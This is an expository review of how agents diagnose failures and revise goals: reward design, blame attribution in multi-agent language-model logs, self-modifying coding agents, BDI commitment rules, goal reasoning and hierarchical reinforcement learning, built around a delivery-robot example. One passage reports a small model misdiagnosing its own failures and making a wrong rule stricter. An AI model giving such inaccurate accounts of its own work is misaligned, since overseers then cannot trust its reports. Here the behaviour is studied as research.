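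The test requires an example of success from a system with the same abilities. If a clerk has to open the door, the delivery doesn't show that a robot without an arm could have succeeded on its own. If nobody can get the parcel into room 12, there is no successful behaviour to score. When only a delivery earns reward, every run then scores 0, and anyone who applied the rule mechanically would blame the reward function when the actual cause was a locked door.

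Ng warns that when designers try one improvement after another, whether they fix the real problem is largely luck. Yet people commonly write reward functions this way, changing the formula until the robot does what they want. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that the resulting formula can suit the learning algorithm they tested it with but work less well with others. They also found that experts tended to judge each action separately, although the learner maximises the total reward. The reward for entering room 12 has this flaw, since each entry looks worth rewarding by itself.

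*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to design reward functions by trial and error. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code, and a learning algorithm trained a simulated robot with each. GPT-4 then received a summary of the training, including how each part of the reward had changed over time, and wrote new versions. The final reward functions did better than ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

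*Eureka* did not test whether the reward function was the right thing to change. It kept the learning algorithm the same and responded to every failure with a new reward formula. Changing the reward can help even when training is at fault, because a reward function both states the goal and guides the learner toward it. If a robot gets 1 point for a delivery and 0 for everything else, the reward states the goal correctly but gives no guidance on how to reach it. Extra points for approaching the room may help the robot learn. *Eureka* selected the best formula using a separate measure of success that GPT-4 could not alter, so GPT-4 was revising only the guidance.

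### Reading the log of a failed run

When a system has separate parts, designers can look for the fault by correcting one part and seeing what changes. Ng illustrates this with an invented face-recognition system that is right 85% of the time. The designers replace each stage's output in turn with the correct answer, keeping the earlier corrections in place. Removing the background perfectly raises accuracy only to 85.1%, but finding the face perfectly raises it to 91%, and marking the eyes perfectly raises it to 95%. Face detection and eye marking therefore offer the most room for improvement. The gain from correcting each stage depends on the order of the corrections, because a stage may matter less once the ones before it are perfect.

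Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, used a similar idea to define the cause of a failure in a team of language-model agents. In such a team, one agent might browse the web while another reads files and a third coordinates them. Take a failed run and correct one agent's mistake at one step, with the later steps adjusted to fit. If the team would then have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error. When there are several, the earliest counts as the cause:

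```
(i*, t*)  =  the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which  Z(τ) = 1  and  Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0
```

Here τ is the failed run, τ^(i,t) is the run with agent i's action at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Taken literally, the definition could count even a harmless early slip as decisive, because the later steps become correct as well. People who apply it therefore have to judge which mistakes were serious enough to matter.

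Zhang and colleagues had three experts locate the cause of failure in 184 failed runs from 127 systems attempting questions that required web searches, files and other tools. For each run, an expert named one responsible agent and one step, gave a reason, and marked any label they were unsure of. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and discussed these until they agreed. They then checked one another's work. The process took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run.

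Part of the experts' work was to separate faults in the goal from faults in the attempt. If an agent had failed to find a fact on a website, the expert had to visit the site to check whether the fact was there. But the labels could not mark a task as impossible, because every failure had to have a responsible agent. Testing a language model on these labels therefore measures how well it can assign blame within an attempt, not how well it can recognise an impossible task.

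In the main tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over automatically generated and hand-built teams, and over tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

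| Way of reading | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method of reading a run that best identifies the agent at fault differs from the one that best identifies the step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the need for an overview of the run when naming an agent, and to the trouble language models have finding a particular detail in a long text. Reading step by step avoids the long text, but the model has to judge a mistake before seeing its consequences, so it can stop searching too soon, at an early error that the team later corrected.

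Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches on the hand-built team's logs. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. This raised its accuracy at finding the step at fault from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as much text as a single reading of the log. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at this was close to zero. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not reliably better than GPT-4o.

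These models are now old, and the figures are of little use for judging what current ones can do. Even in 2025, though, the diagnoses were more useful in aggregate than individually. Across all the hand-built team's failures, each way of reading correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, but an agent that has to repair its last mistake needs a diagnosis of that particular failure.

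### Agents that rewrite themselves after a failure

A system that repairs itself can test its diagnosis by making the repair and trying again. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents, does this repeatedly. It picks an agent from its archive and, usually, one task that the agent failed. A language model reads the log of that failure and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent then implements it in the original agent's code. The system tests the modified agent on a set of programming tasks and may add it to the archive.

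The best agents in the archive improve over time, but not necessarily because the diagnoses are right. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this using the system's public logs. The task to diagnose was chosen at random from those the agent had failed, so if the diagnosis didn't contribute to the repair, the modified agent should solve that task no more often than the other failed tasks. Of 145 modifications, 12 (8.3%) repaired the failure that had prompted them, while about 16 would have done so by chance. The repair rate for the other failures was 11.6%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

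An advantage of 8 percentage points would probably have shown up, so the diagnosis is unlikely to have a large effect, though it could have a small one. The comparison would also not detect a repair that helped with all failures equally, such as a fix to a tool that every task uses. Something like this may have happened, since the proposals are supposed to be general improvements, and three different failures led to the same one, which was to let the agent edit a few lines without rewriting the whole file.

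He also examined goals that the designers had written themselves. If at least a tenth of an agent's tasks had ended without any change to the code, the system had a 25% chance of assigning that agent the goal of fixing this. It also randomly assigned a different goal to some of the agents that had run out of context, the amount of text that a language model can process at once. Because the goals were assigned at random among eligible agents, those that got a goal can be compared fairly with those that did not.

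At first sight, the named goals worked very well. Every working agent that had received one showed less of the targeted fault than its predecessor. For tasks that ended without a change to the code, the average reduction was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points after other modifications. However, this comparison leaves out all the attempts that did not produce a working agent, meaning one that ran and got through at least 50 test tasks. The figures for the context goal show how much that matters:

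| | Attempts | Working agents | Working agents with less of the fault | Share of working agents | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context goal | 34 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 18% |
| Other modifications | 206 | about 82 | 26 | 32% | 13% |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike before anybody changes the code, but the agents that still work afterwards may no longer be alike if the goal affects which ones break. Only 18% of the attempts with the context goal produced a working agent, compared with 40% of the others. If a modification either fixed the fault or broke the agent, every agent that still worked would be fixed, even if the modification broke nine agents in ten.

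The second analysis estimates the effect of assigning a goal, whereas the descriptive analysis covers only the surviving agents. It counts every attempt, which preserves the random assignment, and adjusts for some agents having had a better chance than others of receiving the goal. By this estimate, the goals raised the chance of getting a working agent with less of the fault by 10 percentage points for missing code changes and by 3 points for context. With only 25 and 34 attempts at the two goals, differences of this size could easily be chance.

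Naming the fault did not lead to higher scores either. Modifications with a named goal raised the score by 0.34 points on average, and those based on the system's own diagnosis raised it by 0.33. A typical modification in the main run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others, so a successful repair might not raise the total score.

The system can improve even if its diagnoses are wrong, because it keeps the modifications that happen to work. He simulated the main run with modifications that helped or harmed at random, with no effect on average. The best simulated agent typically solved 51% of the tasks, compared with 50% in the real run. A rising score is therefore poor evidence of correct diagnosis, though the simulation doesn't prove that the real improvements were undirected. In related work he cites, Melcer and colleagues optimised the instructions given to language models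 and got about the same results with deliberately wrong feedback.

In He's own experiments, small language models revised the written instructions they followed when answering questions. The model making the revision saw the failed question and its correct answer, and the diagnosis did have an effect. Revisions to sound instructions repaired the question shown 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time. But the average score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points, because a revision repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. Many of the broken answers were too long or in the wrong format because the model had rewritten the line that controlled length and format.

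When He planted wrong rules in the instructions, so that many failures had the same cause, revisions repaired about 21 failures and broke about 11 correct answers. In a second experiment, one wrong rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. He showed the model failures from unrelated categories and varied which part of the instructions it could change. When it could change only the arithmetic section, its revisions repaired 65% of new questions that the rule had spoiled, even though it had seen no relevant failure, compared with 8% when it could rewrite everything.

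Another planted rule told the model to write counts in words, although the answer key expected digits. After each of 12 failures caused by this rule, the model wrote a diagnosis and revised its instructions. Six of the diagnoses said the model had not followed the rule, when it had lost the point because it answered "five" as instructed. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two made the rule stricter. The model had been asked to keep the rules about answer format, but when He lifted that restriction in a small follow-up, only 1 revision in 11 fixed the problem.

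## When should a planning agent drop or change a goal?

After a failure, Autognostic repairs a program's reasoning and leaves its highest-level task unchanged. To revise a goal, an agent needs a record of the goal that is separate from its plans. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues write in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that many languages for programming software agents had no place for such a record. These languages offered only "goals-to-do", which are sequences of actions, and no "goals-to-be", which describe a state to bring about. If the delivery robot stores only "take the lift, turn left, enter the second door", it has nothing left to pursue when the lift breaks down. Storing "the parcel is in room 12" lets it look for another way there, and its programmers can write rules for when to delete that goal.

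In GOAL, the language that de Boer and colleagues designed to fill this gap, an agent keeps a list of beliefs and a list of goals, and it cannot have a goal that it believes it has already reached. As soon as the robot believes that the parcel is in room 12, the goal disappears from its list. To remove a goal for any other reason, the programmer uses a "drop" instruction. The automatic rule can remove a goal too early if the robot's beliefs are wrong. For example, if the camera misreads "17" as "12", the robot deletes the goal while the parcel is in room 17.

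### Three rules for keeping a goal

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compared several rules for giving up. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. An intention here is a goal or action that the agent has committed itself to. Leaving out some of the logical notation, their three commitment strategies for an intended result φ are:

```
blind:          keep φ  until  BEL(φ)
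single-minded:  keep φ  until  BEL(φ)  or  not BEL(φ is still possible)
open-minded:    keep φ  until  BEL(φ)  or  not GOAL(φ is still possible)
```

BEL(φ) means that the agent believes φ, and GOAL marks what it wants. A blindly committed agent stops only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops when it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps its intention for as long as the result is still one of its goals. The delivery robot would behave differently under each rule:

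| What the robot finds out | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is in room 12 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The lift is out of order, but there is a ramp | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal |
| Room 12 is locked for good | Keeps the goal | Drops it | Drops it |
| The clerk has cancelled the delivery | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal | Drops it, if the robot wants only what the clerk wants |

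The open-minded robot gives up on the locked room because Rao and Georgeff do not let an agent have a goal it believes it cannot reach. Only this robot returns an unwanted parcel, and the rule does not limit what can make it stop wanting to make a delivery.

Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A robot of this kind would call off the delivery if the clerk did. But once it had chosen the ramp, it would not reconsider that choice while it believed the ramp was passable.

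In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend only what it believes possible, so a blindly committed robot must keep believing it can get into a locked room for as long as it intends to. Another axiom rules out endless postponement, so every agent eventually gives up each intention. Since a blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, Rao and Georgeff can prove that it will eventually believe this. If the room stays locked, that belief will be false. For agents whose beliefs are always true, the theorem guarantees success, so such an agent could never have committed itself to reaching a room that stays locked.

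Rao and Georgeff concede that these theorems are less useful than one would like. The other two strategies guarantee success only if the agent keeps believing the goal is possible, or keeps wanting it, until it believes it has succeeded. The agent cannot control whether this happens.

A practical difficulty is that belief in this logic is all or nothing. An agent believes a statement only if it is true in every situation that the agent considers possible. After five failures, the robot in the earlier calculation gave a 42% probability to "infeasible". If it had strictly followed the single-minded rule, it would have dropped the delivery long before, as soon as it considered a locked door possible. Designers could instead count the goal as possible until the probability that it is feasible falls below a threshold, but they would have to choose one that suits the stakes.

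### How often to reconsider

The commitment rules define good reasons for dropping a goal, but they don't specify how often an agent should stop to check for them. Checking takes time. If the robot pauses for ten seconds whenever somebody walks past, it loses ten minutes to every sixty passers-by.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. They found that commitment was an effective strategy.

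Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger set of experiments that confirmed this. In the new version of Tileworld, the agent had to refuel and earned more points for matching a tile's shape to the hole, which gave it more to think about. Pollack's team combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed interrupted its actions whenever it noticed a change.

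The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, but its advantage first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. The evidence for a difference was strongest at the seventh of the 11 rates. At the slowest and fastest rates the gap could easily have been chance, and at the fastest both agents failed at nearly everything. In a slow world, few new options appear and there is usually enough time to consider them. As changes come faster, the agent loses more by stopping to think, so commitment helps more. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of the available tasks, so ignoring a good option hurts its score more.

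These experiments varied how readily an agent considered new options while it was busy. They did not test how it should treat a goal that keeps failing, so they don't show how often the robot should re-examine room 12. But the mechanism Pollack studied suggests a design. It screens out options that conflict with the current plan, unless they look important enough to trigger a predefined override. A robot built this way could ignore passers-by but reconsider at once when it sees a "closed permanently" sign, if someone had listed such signs as triggers.

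### One failed plan in the goal life cycle

An open-minded agent can drop a goal, but the commitment rules do not specify what it should pursue instead. Research on goal reasoning covers agents that form, select and manage their own goals. In *Goal Reasoning*, a collection of workshop papers, Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) contrast these agents with ones that can divide a goal into subgoals but must be told which goals to achieve. The field had no mature applications at the time.

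One paper in the collection, by Bobrow and colleagues, describes a simulated car that hits an unexpected patch of ice at a turn. With its goal reasoning switched off, the driving program turned the wheel further when the car skidded, and the car crashed into a building. With goal reasoning on, the program suspended the goal of following its route and prioritized regaining control. It steered in the direction of the skid and braked, so it missed the turn but stopped safely. It then resumed the old goal, planned a new route, and added ice to its list of hazards. The next time, it drove around the patch. The goal of reaching the destination was sound throughout, but pursuing it during the skid would have caused the crash.

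ActorSim, a toolkit from the US Naval Research Laboratory, organises such decisions as a life cycle that every goal goes through. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The agent formulates a goal, selects it from the goals it could pursue, and expands it into one or more plans. It then commits to one plan, dispatches it for execution and evaluates the outcome. Suppose the delivery robot has formulated and selected the goal "the parcel is in room 12" and expanded it into two plans, one using the lift and the east corridor and the other using the ramp and the west corridor. It commits to the first plan, sets out, and finds a ladder across the east corridor.

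- It could repair the plan by driving around the ladder through the copy room and keeping the rest of the route. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, includes repair among the stages of the cycle.
- It could commit to the other expansion, go back and take the ramp.
- If painters have blocked both corridors until noon, it could defer the goal and deliver something else in the meantime.
- If room 12 has been walled up, it could drop the goal and formulate a new one, such as leaving the parcel at the front desk.

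The first two responses change only the method, and the last two revise the goal. Brameld and colleagues treat dropping as the worst case, but the order of the responses does not determine which one is right. To choose between deferring and dropping, the robot must predict whether the obstacle will go away. If it wrongly expects the painters to leave, it may keep a hopeless goal on its list indefinitely. This is less wasteful than driving to the room repeatedly, but the recipient still has no parcel and nobody has looked for an alternative.

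### Harmless surprises and real problems

In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues call any mismatch between what an agent expects and what it observes an anomaly. For an anomaly to count as a problem, the agent must have a goal that no plan can achieve without first removing the anomaly. A ladder in a corridor, for example, is a problem only if the robot needs the corridor. The agent must also have an explanation that traces the anomaly to a cause it was not itself trying to bring about. It then forms a new goal of removing that cause.

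They tested the idea with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. The vehicle starts with three goals: to clear each of two areas in the shipping lane where mines are likely, and to return home. On the way, it finds unexpected mines. The agent carries on if a mine is outside the lane, where it is harmless to shipping, but forms a new goal to clear a mine that is inside the lane, between the two areas.

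Kondrakunta and colleagues compared this goal-driven agent with two others. The baseline agent planned only for its original goals and ignored every surprise. The eager agent cleared every unexpected mine it met. After a delay of 0 to 2 seconds of simulated time, six ships tried to cross waters with few, some or many mines.

With no delay, hardly any ships got through, whichever agent was used. After one second, the baseline agent had cleared both areas and was heading home, but it had left the mines between them. The eager agent had spent time outside the lane and had not yet reached the second area. The goal-driven agent had cleared some of the mines between the areas and some in the second. At medium and high mine densities, it got two more ships across than the eager agent. At low density, the two performed almost identically because there was little outside the lane to distract the eager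 agent. Overall, the goal-driven agent also did better than the baseline. Delays beyond 1.5 seconds made no difference because all three agents had finished by then.

In a second simulation, the agent ran an institution whose employees sometimes disagreed with its new policies. The baseline agent ignored all disagreements, and its reputation was negative within 50 policies. The eager agent paid to settle every disagreement and was slightly ahead for a while, but it ran out of money after 140 policies and its reputation began to fall. The goal-driven agent still had money because it paid only to settle disagreements that could lead to a strike. Kondrakunta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with unlimited resources would not need to be selective.

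In the mine scenario, however, the designers decided which surprises mattered. They wrote the agent's possible explanations by hand, and one of them matched any mine in the shipping lane. None of the vehicle's three starting goals involved ships, and the vehicle could presumably have steered around a mine on its way to the second area. The mine was a problem because of what the designers wanted, which they had built into the explanation. In a harbour where ships used a different lane, the same agent would therefore clear the wrong mines.

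### When no plan exists

Sometimes an agent has nothing to try, because its planner finds no plan at all. Planning researchers usually describe a task with three elements, which Cox writes as follows:

```
P = (Σ, s_0, g)        Σ = (S, A, γ)
```

Here s_0 is the starting state and g is the goal. Σ is the model of the domain, made up of the possible states S, the available actions A and a function γ that gives the state each action leads to. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s_0 to a state where g is true.

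If there are finitely many states, a planner can in principle prove that no plan exists. It begins with the starting state, adds every state that a single action can reach, and repeats this until no new states appear:

```
R_0  =  { s_0 }
R_k+1  =  R_k  ∪  { γ(s, a) : s in R_k, a an action available in s }
```

If g is false in every state of the final set, the task is unsolvable. But the sets can become very large, since even twenty doors that can each be open or closed have more than a million combinations. A shorter proof uses a property that is true at the start, that no action can change, and that contradicts the goal. For the robot without an arm, this property could be "the parcel is outside room 12 and the only door is closed", because none of its actions opens the door or takes a parcel through a closed one. A planner that runs out of time has not proved that the task is unsolvable.

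A proof that there is no plan does not show what to do next. In 2010, Göbelbecker and colleagues proposed that a planner in this position should look for "excuses". An excuse is a minimal change to the starting situation or the goal that would make a plan possible. Suppose two closed doors stand between the robot and room 12. The first is a fire door that opens automatically for any robot with a radio pass, which this robot lacks. The second is the door of room 12, which has an ordinary handle. Three facts about the starting situation could be different:

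| Change to the starting situation | Is there a plan? | Is the change minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has a pass | No, the room door is closed | |
| Fire door is open | No, the room door is closed | |
| Room door is open | No, the fire door is closed | |
| Robot has a pass, fire door is open | No, the room door is closed | |
| Robot has a pass, room door is open | Yes | Yes |
| Fire door is open, room door is open | Yes | Yes |
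| All three | Yes | No, the robot needs only the pass or the open fire door |

Both excuses in the table include an open room door, so the clerk will have to open that door whatever happens at the fire door. The robot could send the clerk either excuse as a request for help.

The planner could also change the goal. If "the parcel is in room 12" becomes "the parcel is at the front desk", there is a plan and nobody has to open a door. Changing the goal is one change and opening both doors is two, so a planner that only counted changes would give up on room 12, even if the clerk would gladly have opened the doors. Designers have to decide how heavily to weight each change before the planner can compare them. They also have to decide which facts the planner may change. Otherwise, it could propose that the parcel started in room 12, which makes the task solvable without any action.

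### An unsolvable model and an infeasible goal

A proof that a goal is unsolvable depends on the robot's list of actions as well as its map. The door of room 12 might be a swing door that the robot could open by driving slowly into it. If nobody included pushing in the list, the planner will correctly prove that the model contains no plan, even though the robot could make the delivery. A plan can also work in the model but fail in the building because the model leaves out a door.

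Cox discusses tasks that an agent cannot solve with the states and actions it knows about, which Sarathy and Scheutz named "MacGyver problems". The agent has to learn or infer what else is possible in the larger world, extending or contracting its model step by step until it finds a plan. An agent without a plan can therefore look for help, revise its goal, or revise its model, and a proof that no plan exists under its current model does not determine which it should do.

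However, the short proof about room 12 does show which assumptions to test. It assumes that there is only one door and that none of the robot's actions can open it. A gentle push would test the second assumption directly. This makes the proof more useful than a long list of failed deliveries, which may never include a push. But a designer may have to add pushing to the robot's actions before it can run the test.

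### What people have to supply

Explicit rules are easy to inspect. If a single-minded robot abandons a delivery, an engineer can find the belief that made it stop and check whether it was true. If an excuse is absurd, the engineer can see which change to forbid. A neural network that has learned to avoid room 12 may contain no separate statement of the goal or of the reason for giving up.

But the rules work only if the agent has access to the reasons behind a goal, and it often does not. Cox illustrates this with the toy blocks that planning researchers have used for decades. A planner can follow an instruction to put block A on block B, but it has no information about why anybody would want that. If the blocks are the walls of a house and the next piece is a roof to keep out the rain, the agent can recognise that the roof is pointless when the house will never be used. The three-part description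 of a task does not include such reasons. The delivery robot could use that description to prove that room 12 is unreachable, but not to discover that nobody there needs the parcel. Cox wants agents to infer the reasons themselves, but says he has not solved this.

People also have to supply the rules for choosing goals. In the original ActorSim, programmers wrote them in code. Brameld and colleagues instead let a human trainer correct the system during a simulated earthquake rescue. When the trainer disagrees with the system's choice of goal, the trainer tells it which difference from earlier cases matters, and the system adds an exception. For example, the rule "do nothing" gains the exception "unless a person is buried, in which case dig them out". The trainer taught a few such rules on a small test map and added one for a map of Kobe. The same rules then worked without further corrections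 on a map of Montreal, where the system created 1,380 goals. However, the trainer taught the system only which goals to form and which to put first, not when to defer or drop a goal because a plan had failed.

The way a goal is written can itself introduce a fault. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, examines a reasoning system in which programmers have often written "avoid being hurt" as "pursue not being hurt". In his example, pressing a button is followed by no hurt 90% of the time, but when a light is on, pressing it leads to hurt 70% of the time. Because pressing is usually followed by no hurt, the system treats it as a way of reaching its goal. It presses the button needlessly when the light is off, and may press it even when the light is on. Xu instead represents an event to avoid as a separate "anti-goal", an approach he checks on four very small cases. The same distinction matters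 when a robot gives up on a locked room. Dropping the goal "the parcel is in room 12" should leave the robot with no goal about that room. If its designers record the change as a goal of keeping parcels out of room 12, the robot will work against the next person who opens the door.

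## How do reinforcement learners that set their own subgoals divide the blame?

Programmers can give a planning agent explicit rules for dropping a goal, but an agent in hierarchical reinforcement learning has to learn which subgoals to set. An upper policy picks a subgoal, such as "be at the lift", based on the situation and the final goal. A lower policy then chooses the individual movements and has a limited number of steps to get there before the upper policy sets another subgoal. This helps because each policy has to learn only a short sequence of decisions.

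If the robot hasn't reached the lift when the steps run out, the subgoal may have been infeasible, or the lower policy may not have learned to reach it yet, as Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018) point out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*. The right answer can change during training because both policies are still learning. A lift the robot cannot reach today may be an easy subgoal after another thousand practice runs, but training won't reveal that if the upper policy has stopped choosing it.

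### Good work on a useless subgoal

*Local Responsibility*, another section of Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, describes a similar problem in a wholesale firm. Alice, the owner, asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios, and Charles wins a large, profitable order. But radios are in short supply, so the firm cannot deliver them. Checking the stock was Bill's job, so Alice has good reason to blame him. It is less clear whether Charles should be rewarded, because he did what Bill asked but the result embarrassed the firm.

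Under what Minsky calls the local scheme, Bill rewards Charles for the order. Charles gets better at selling radios, and will go on selling them even when the warehouse is empty. Under the global scheme, only work that contributes to the top-level goal earns a reward, so Charles gets nothing. In time, he may learn to check the stock himself instead of just obeying Bill. However, Minsky warns that agents under this scheme often learn nothing from an experience. Charles may have sold the radios skilfully, but no reward reinforces that skill.

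The local scheme is also easier to build, because each reward depends only on an agent and its supervisor. The global scheme requires finding out which agents' work was connected to the top goal by an unbroken chain of accomplished subgoals. Minsky thinks the global scheme's caution is appropriate when mistakes are very dangerous or there is plenty of time to learn.

Hierarchical learners usually reward the lower policy for reaching the subgoal and the upper policy for how well the task itself goes. If the upper policy sends a delivery robot into a dead-end corridor and the lower policy drives it there without a mistake, the lower policy still gets full credit. The upper policy has wasted a move, so it learns to choose a different subgoal.

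Minsky adds that credit should depend on which subproblem the work helped to solve. Someone building a tower of blocks may need to push one block aside, but if they concluded that pushing is generally useful, they would never finish another tower. Hierarchical learners deal with this by giving the lower policy its subgoal as an input. The lower policy then applies what it learns about driving into the dead end mainly when its subgoal is to go there.

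### One missed subgoal and three training records

When the lower policy misses its subgoal, the learner has to decide which level should change. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) proposed Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which trains all its levels at the same time. This is difficult because when the lower policy changes, the same subgoal takes the robot to a different place, and the upper policy's experience goes out of date. HAC avoids this problem mainly by training each level as if the levels below it were already perfect.

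The learner divides the blame by changing the records it learns from. Each record contains the starting situation, the action, the reward, the resulting situation and the goal. For the upper policy, the action is the subgoal it set. A policy gets a reward of 0 for an action that reaches its goal and −1 for any other action, so it learns to reach its goal in fewer actions.

Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor with cells numbered from 0 to 12. It starts in cell 0 and has to take a parcel to cell 12. The upper policy sets cell 8 as the subgoal, and the lower policy has five steps, each of which can move the robot by one cell. It moves right three times and then stands still, so the robot ends up in cell 3. Even a perfect lower policy would only have reached cell 5, so the subgoal was infeasible. But the lower policy also wasted two steps. HAC can make three kinds of record from this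 failure:

| Record | Policy that learns from it | Starting cell | Action | Resulting cell | Goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight goal | Lower | 2 | Step right | 3 | Cell 3 instead of 8 | 0 |
| Hindsight action | Upper | 0 | Set cell 3 as subgoal, instead of 8 | 3 | Cell 12 | −1 |
| Subgoal test | Upper | 0 | Set cell 8 as subgoal | 3 | Cell 12 | −5 |

The hindsight-goal record treats cell 3 as if it had been the goal. HAC takes this idea from an earlier method called Hindsight Experience Replay. In the original records, every step toward cell 8 earned −1, so they give the lower policy no example of success. The hindsight-goal record provides one, and the lower policy learns from it how to reach cell 3, which may be useful later. This record assigns no blame to either level for missing cell 8. The goal changes only for training, and the robot still has to deliver the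 parcel to cell 12. HAC also gives the upper policy hindsight goals, by treating a cell the robot reached later in the episode as the final destination.

The hindsight-action record replaces the upper policy's chosen subgoal, cell 8, with cell 3. The result is the same record that would exist if the upper policy had chosen cell 3 and a perfect lower policy had taken the robot there, so the choice of cell 8 is not penalized. In effect, HAC attributes the miss to the lower policy, on the assumption that this policy will improve.

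HAC uses subgoal tests to assign blame to the upper policy. It tests a fraction of the subgoals, 30% in Levy and colleagues' experiments. During a test, the lower policy acts without the random variations it otherwise adds to explore, because a miss caused by exploration would not be evidence against the subgoal. If the lower policy still misses, the upper policy gets a penalty equal in size to the step limit, here −5. HAC ignores whatever happens after the miss when it scores the record, so later changes in the lower policy do not alter the penalty.

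### A subgoal that is too far and one that is not yet reachable

Hindsight actions and subgoal tests give the upper policy conflicting training signals. Hindsight actions teach it what a subgoal would be worth if the lower policy were perfect, while subgoal tests teach it whether the current lower policy can reach that subgoal. Levy and colleagues want both because an upper policy that considered only the lower policy's current ability would have to relearn its choices whenever the lower policy improved, and one that ignored that ability would set subgoals the lower policy can't reach yet.

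For cell 8, the hindsight-action records and the test penalties do not conflict. The robot cannot get from cell 0 to cell 8 in five steps, so no hindsight-action record for that start will contain cell 8. The upper policy gets only penalties, and its estimate of the subgoal's value settles at −5. If HAC made no tests, the upper policy would have no records of this choice. It would have to estimate the value from similar cases, and the estimate might be very high because cell 8 is close to the destination.

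Cell 4 is a less clear-cut case. A perfect lower policy could take the robot from cell 0 to cell 4, then to 9 and then to 12, for a total reward of −2. Suppose the robot has sometimes ended up in cell 4 while exploring, but stops at cell 3 when the upper policy sends it to cell 4 without random variations. If nine records in ten give cell 4 a value of −2 and one gives it −5, the estimate is −2.3. Cell 3 is also worth −2, and the robot reaches it reliably, so the upper policy will prefer cell 3 for now. Once the lower policy learns to reach cell 4, the penalties stop and the upper policy gradually loses its preference for cell 3.

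Both cells get the same penalty, so a failed test cannot show whether a subgoal is too far away or merely too hard for the current lower policy. Only the hindsight actions distinguish the cells, because they record that the robot has reached cell 4 within the step limit. A cell within range that the robot has never reached would look just as bad as cell 8. HAC therefore depends on exploration to correct penalties on reachable subgoals, and outside the tests it chooses a fifth of its actions completely at random.

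Levy and colleagues checked the procedure by changing it. In agents that never tested subgoals, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic ones and gave them high values. Other agents received a penalty after every miss, even when the lower levels were exploring. They also did much worse, probably because nearby subgoals are safer when movements are noisy, so the upper levels chose those and needed many more of them.

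### What HAC achieved

Levy and colleagues tested agents with one, two and three levels in grid worlds and on four simulated robotics tasks. The robotics tasks used a pendulum, a robot arm and a four-legged "ant" that had to reach a location, in one case by passing through several rooms. Three levels did better than two on every task, and two did better than one. Their system was the first to learn three levels in parallel when positions and movements were continuous. In a smaller experiment, they used a line of nine cells and a version of the method that stores its estimates in a table. An agent with two layers of subgoals succeeded almost every time after three episodes, while an agent without subgoals needed eight.

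The table version makes no subgoal tests. It starts with a low estimate for every subgoal and raises the estimate only for cells the robot reaches. This works for a short corridor, but a neural network cannot easily keep a low estimate for one subgoal while it learns about others, because changing its weights for one changes its estimates for the rest.

### Rewriting old subgoals

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a system that has the same two-part structure but handles out-of-date experience differently. HIRO rewards the lower policy for getting close to the subgoal, even if the policy does not reach it. When HIRO reuses an old record, it replaces the subgoal with one that would probably have led the current lower policy to make the same movements.

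Suppose an old record shows that the upper policy set cell 8 as the subgoal and the robot stopped in cell 3. The lower policy has since improved, but it tends to stop one cell short of its target. Sending it to cell 4 would now produce the old movements, so HIRO changes the record to "subgoal 4 led to cell 3". HAC would have recorded "subgoal 3 led to cell 3". HIRO's upper policy can therefore learn to compensate for the lower policy's tendency to stop short, but it has to adjust again when that tendency disappears. HIRO chooses the replacement from ten candidates, including the original subgoal and the place the robot actually reached, so the match is only approximate.

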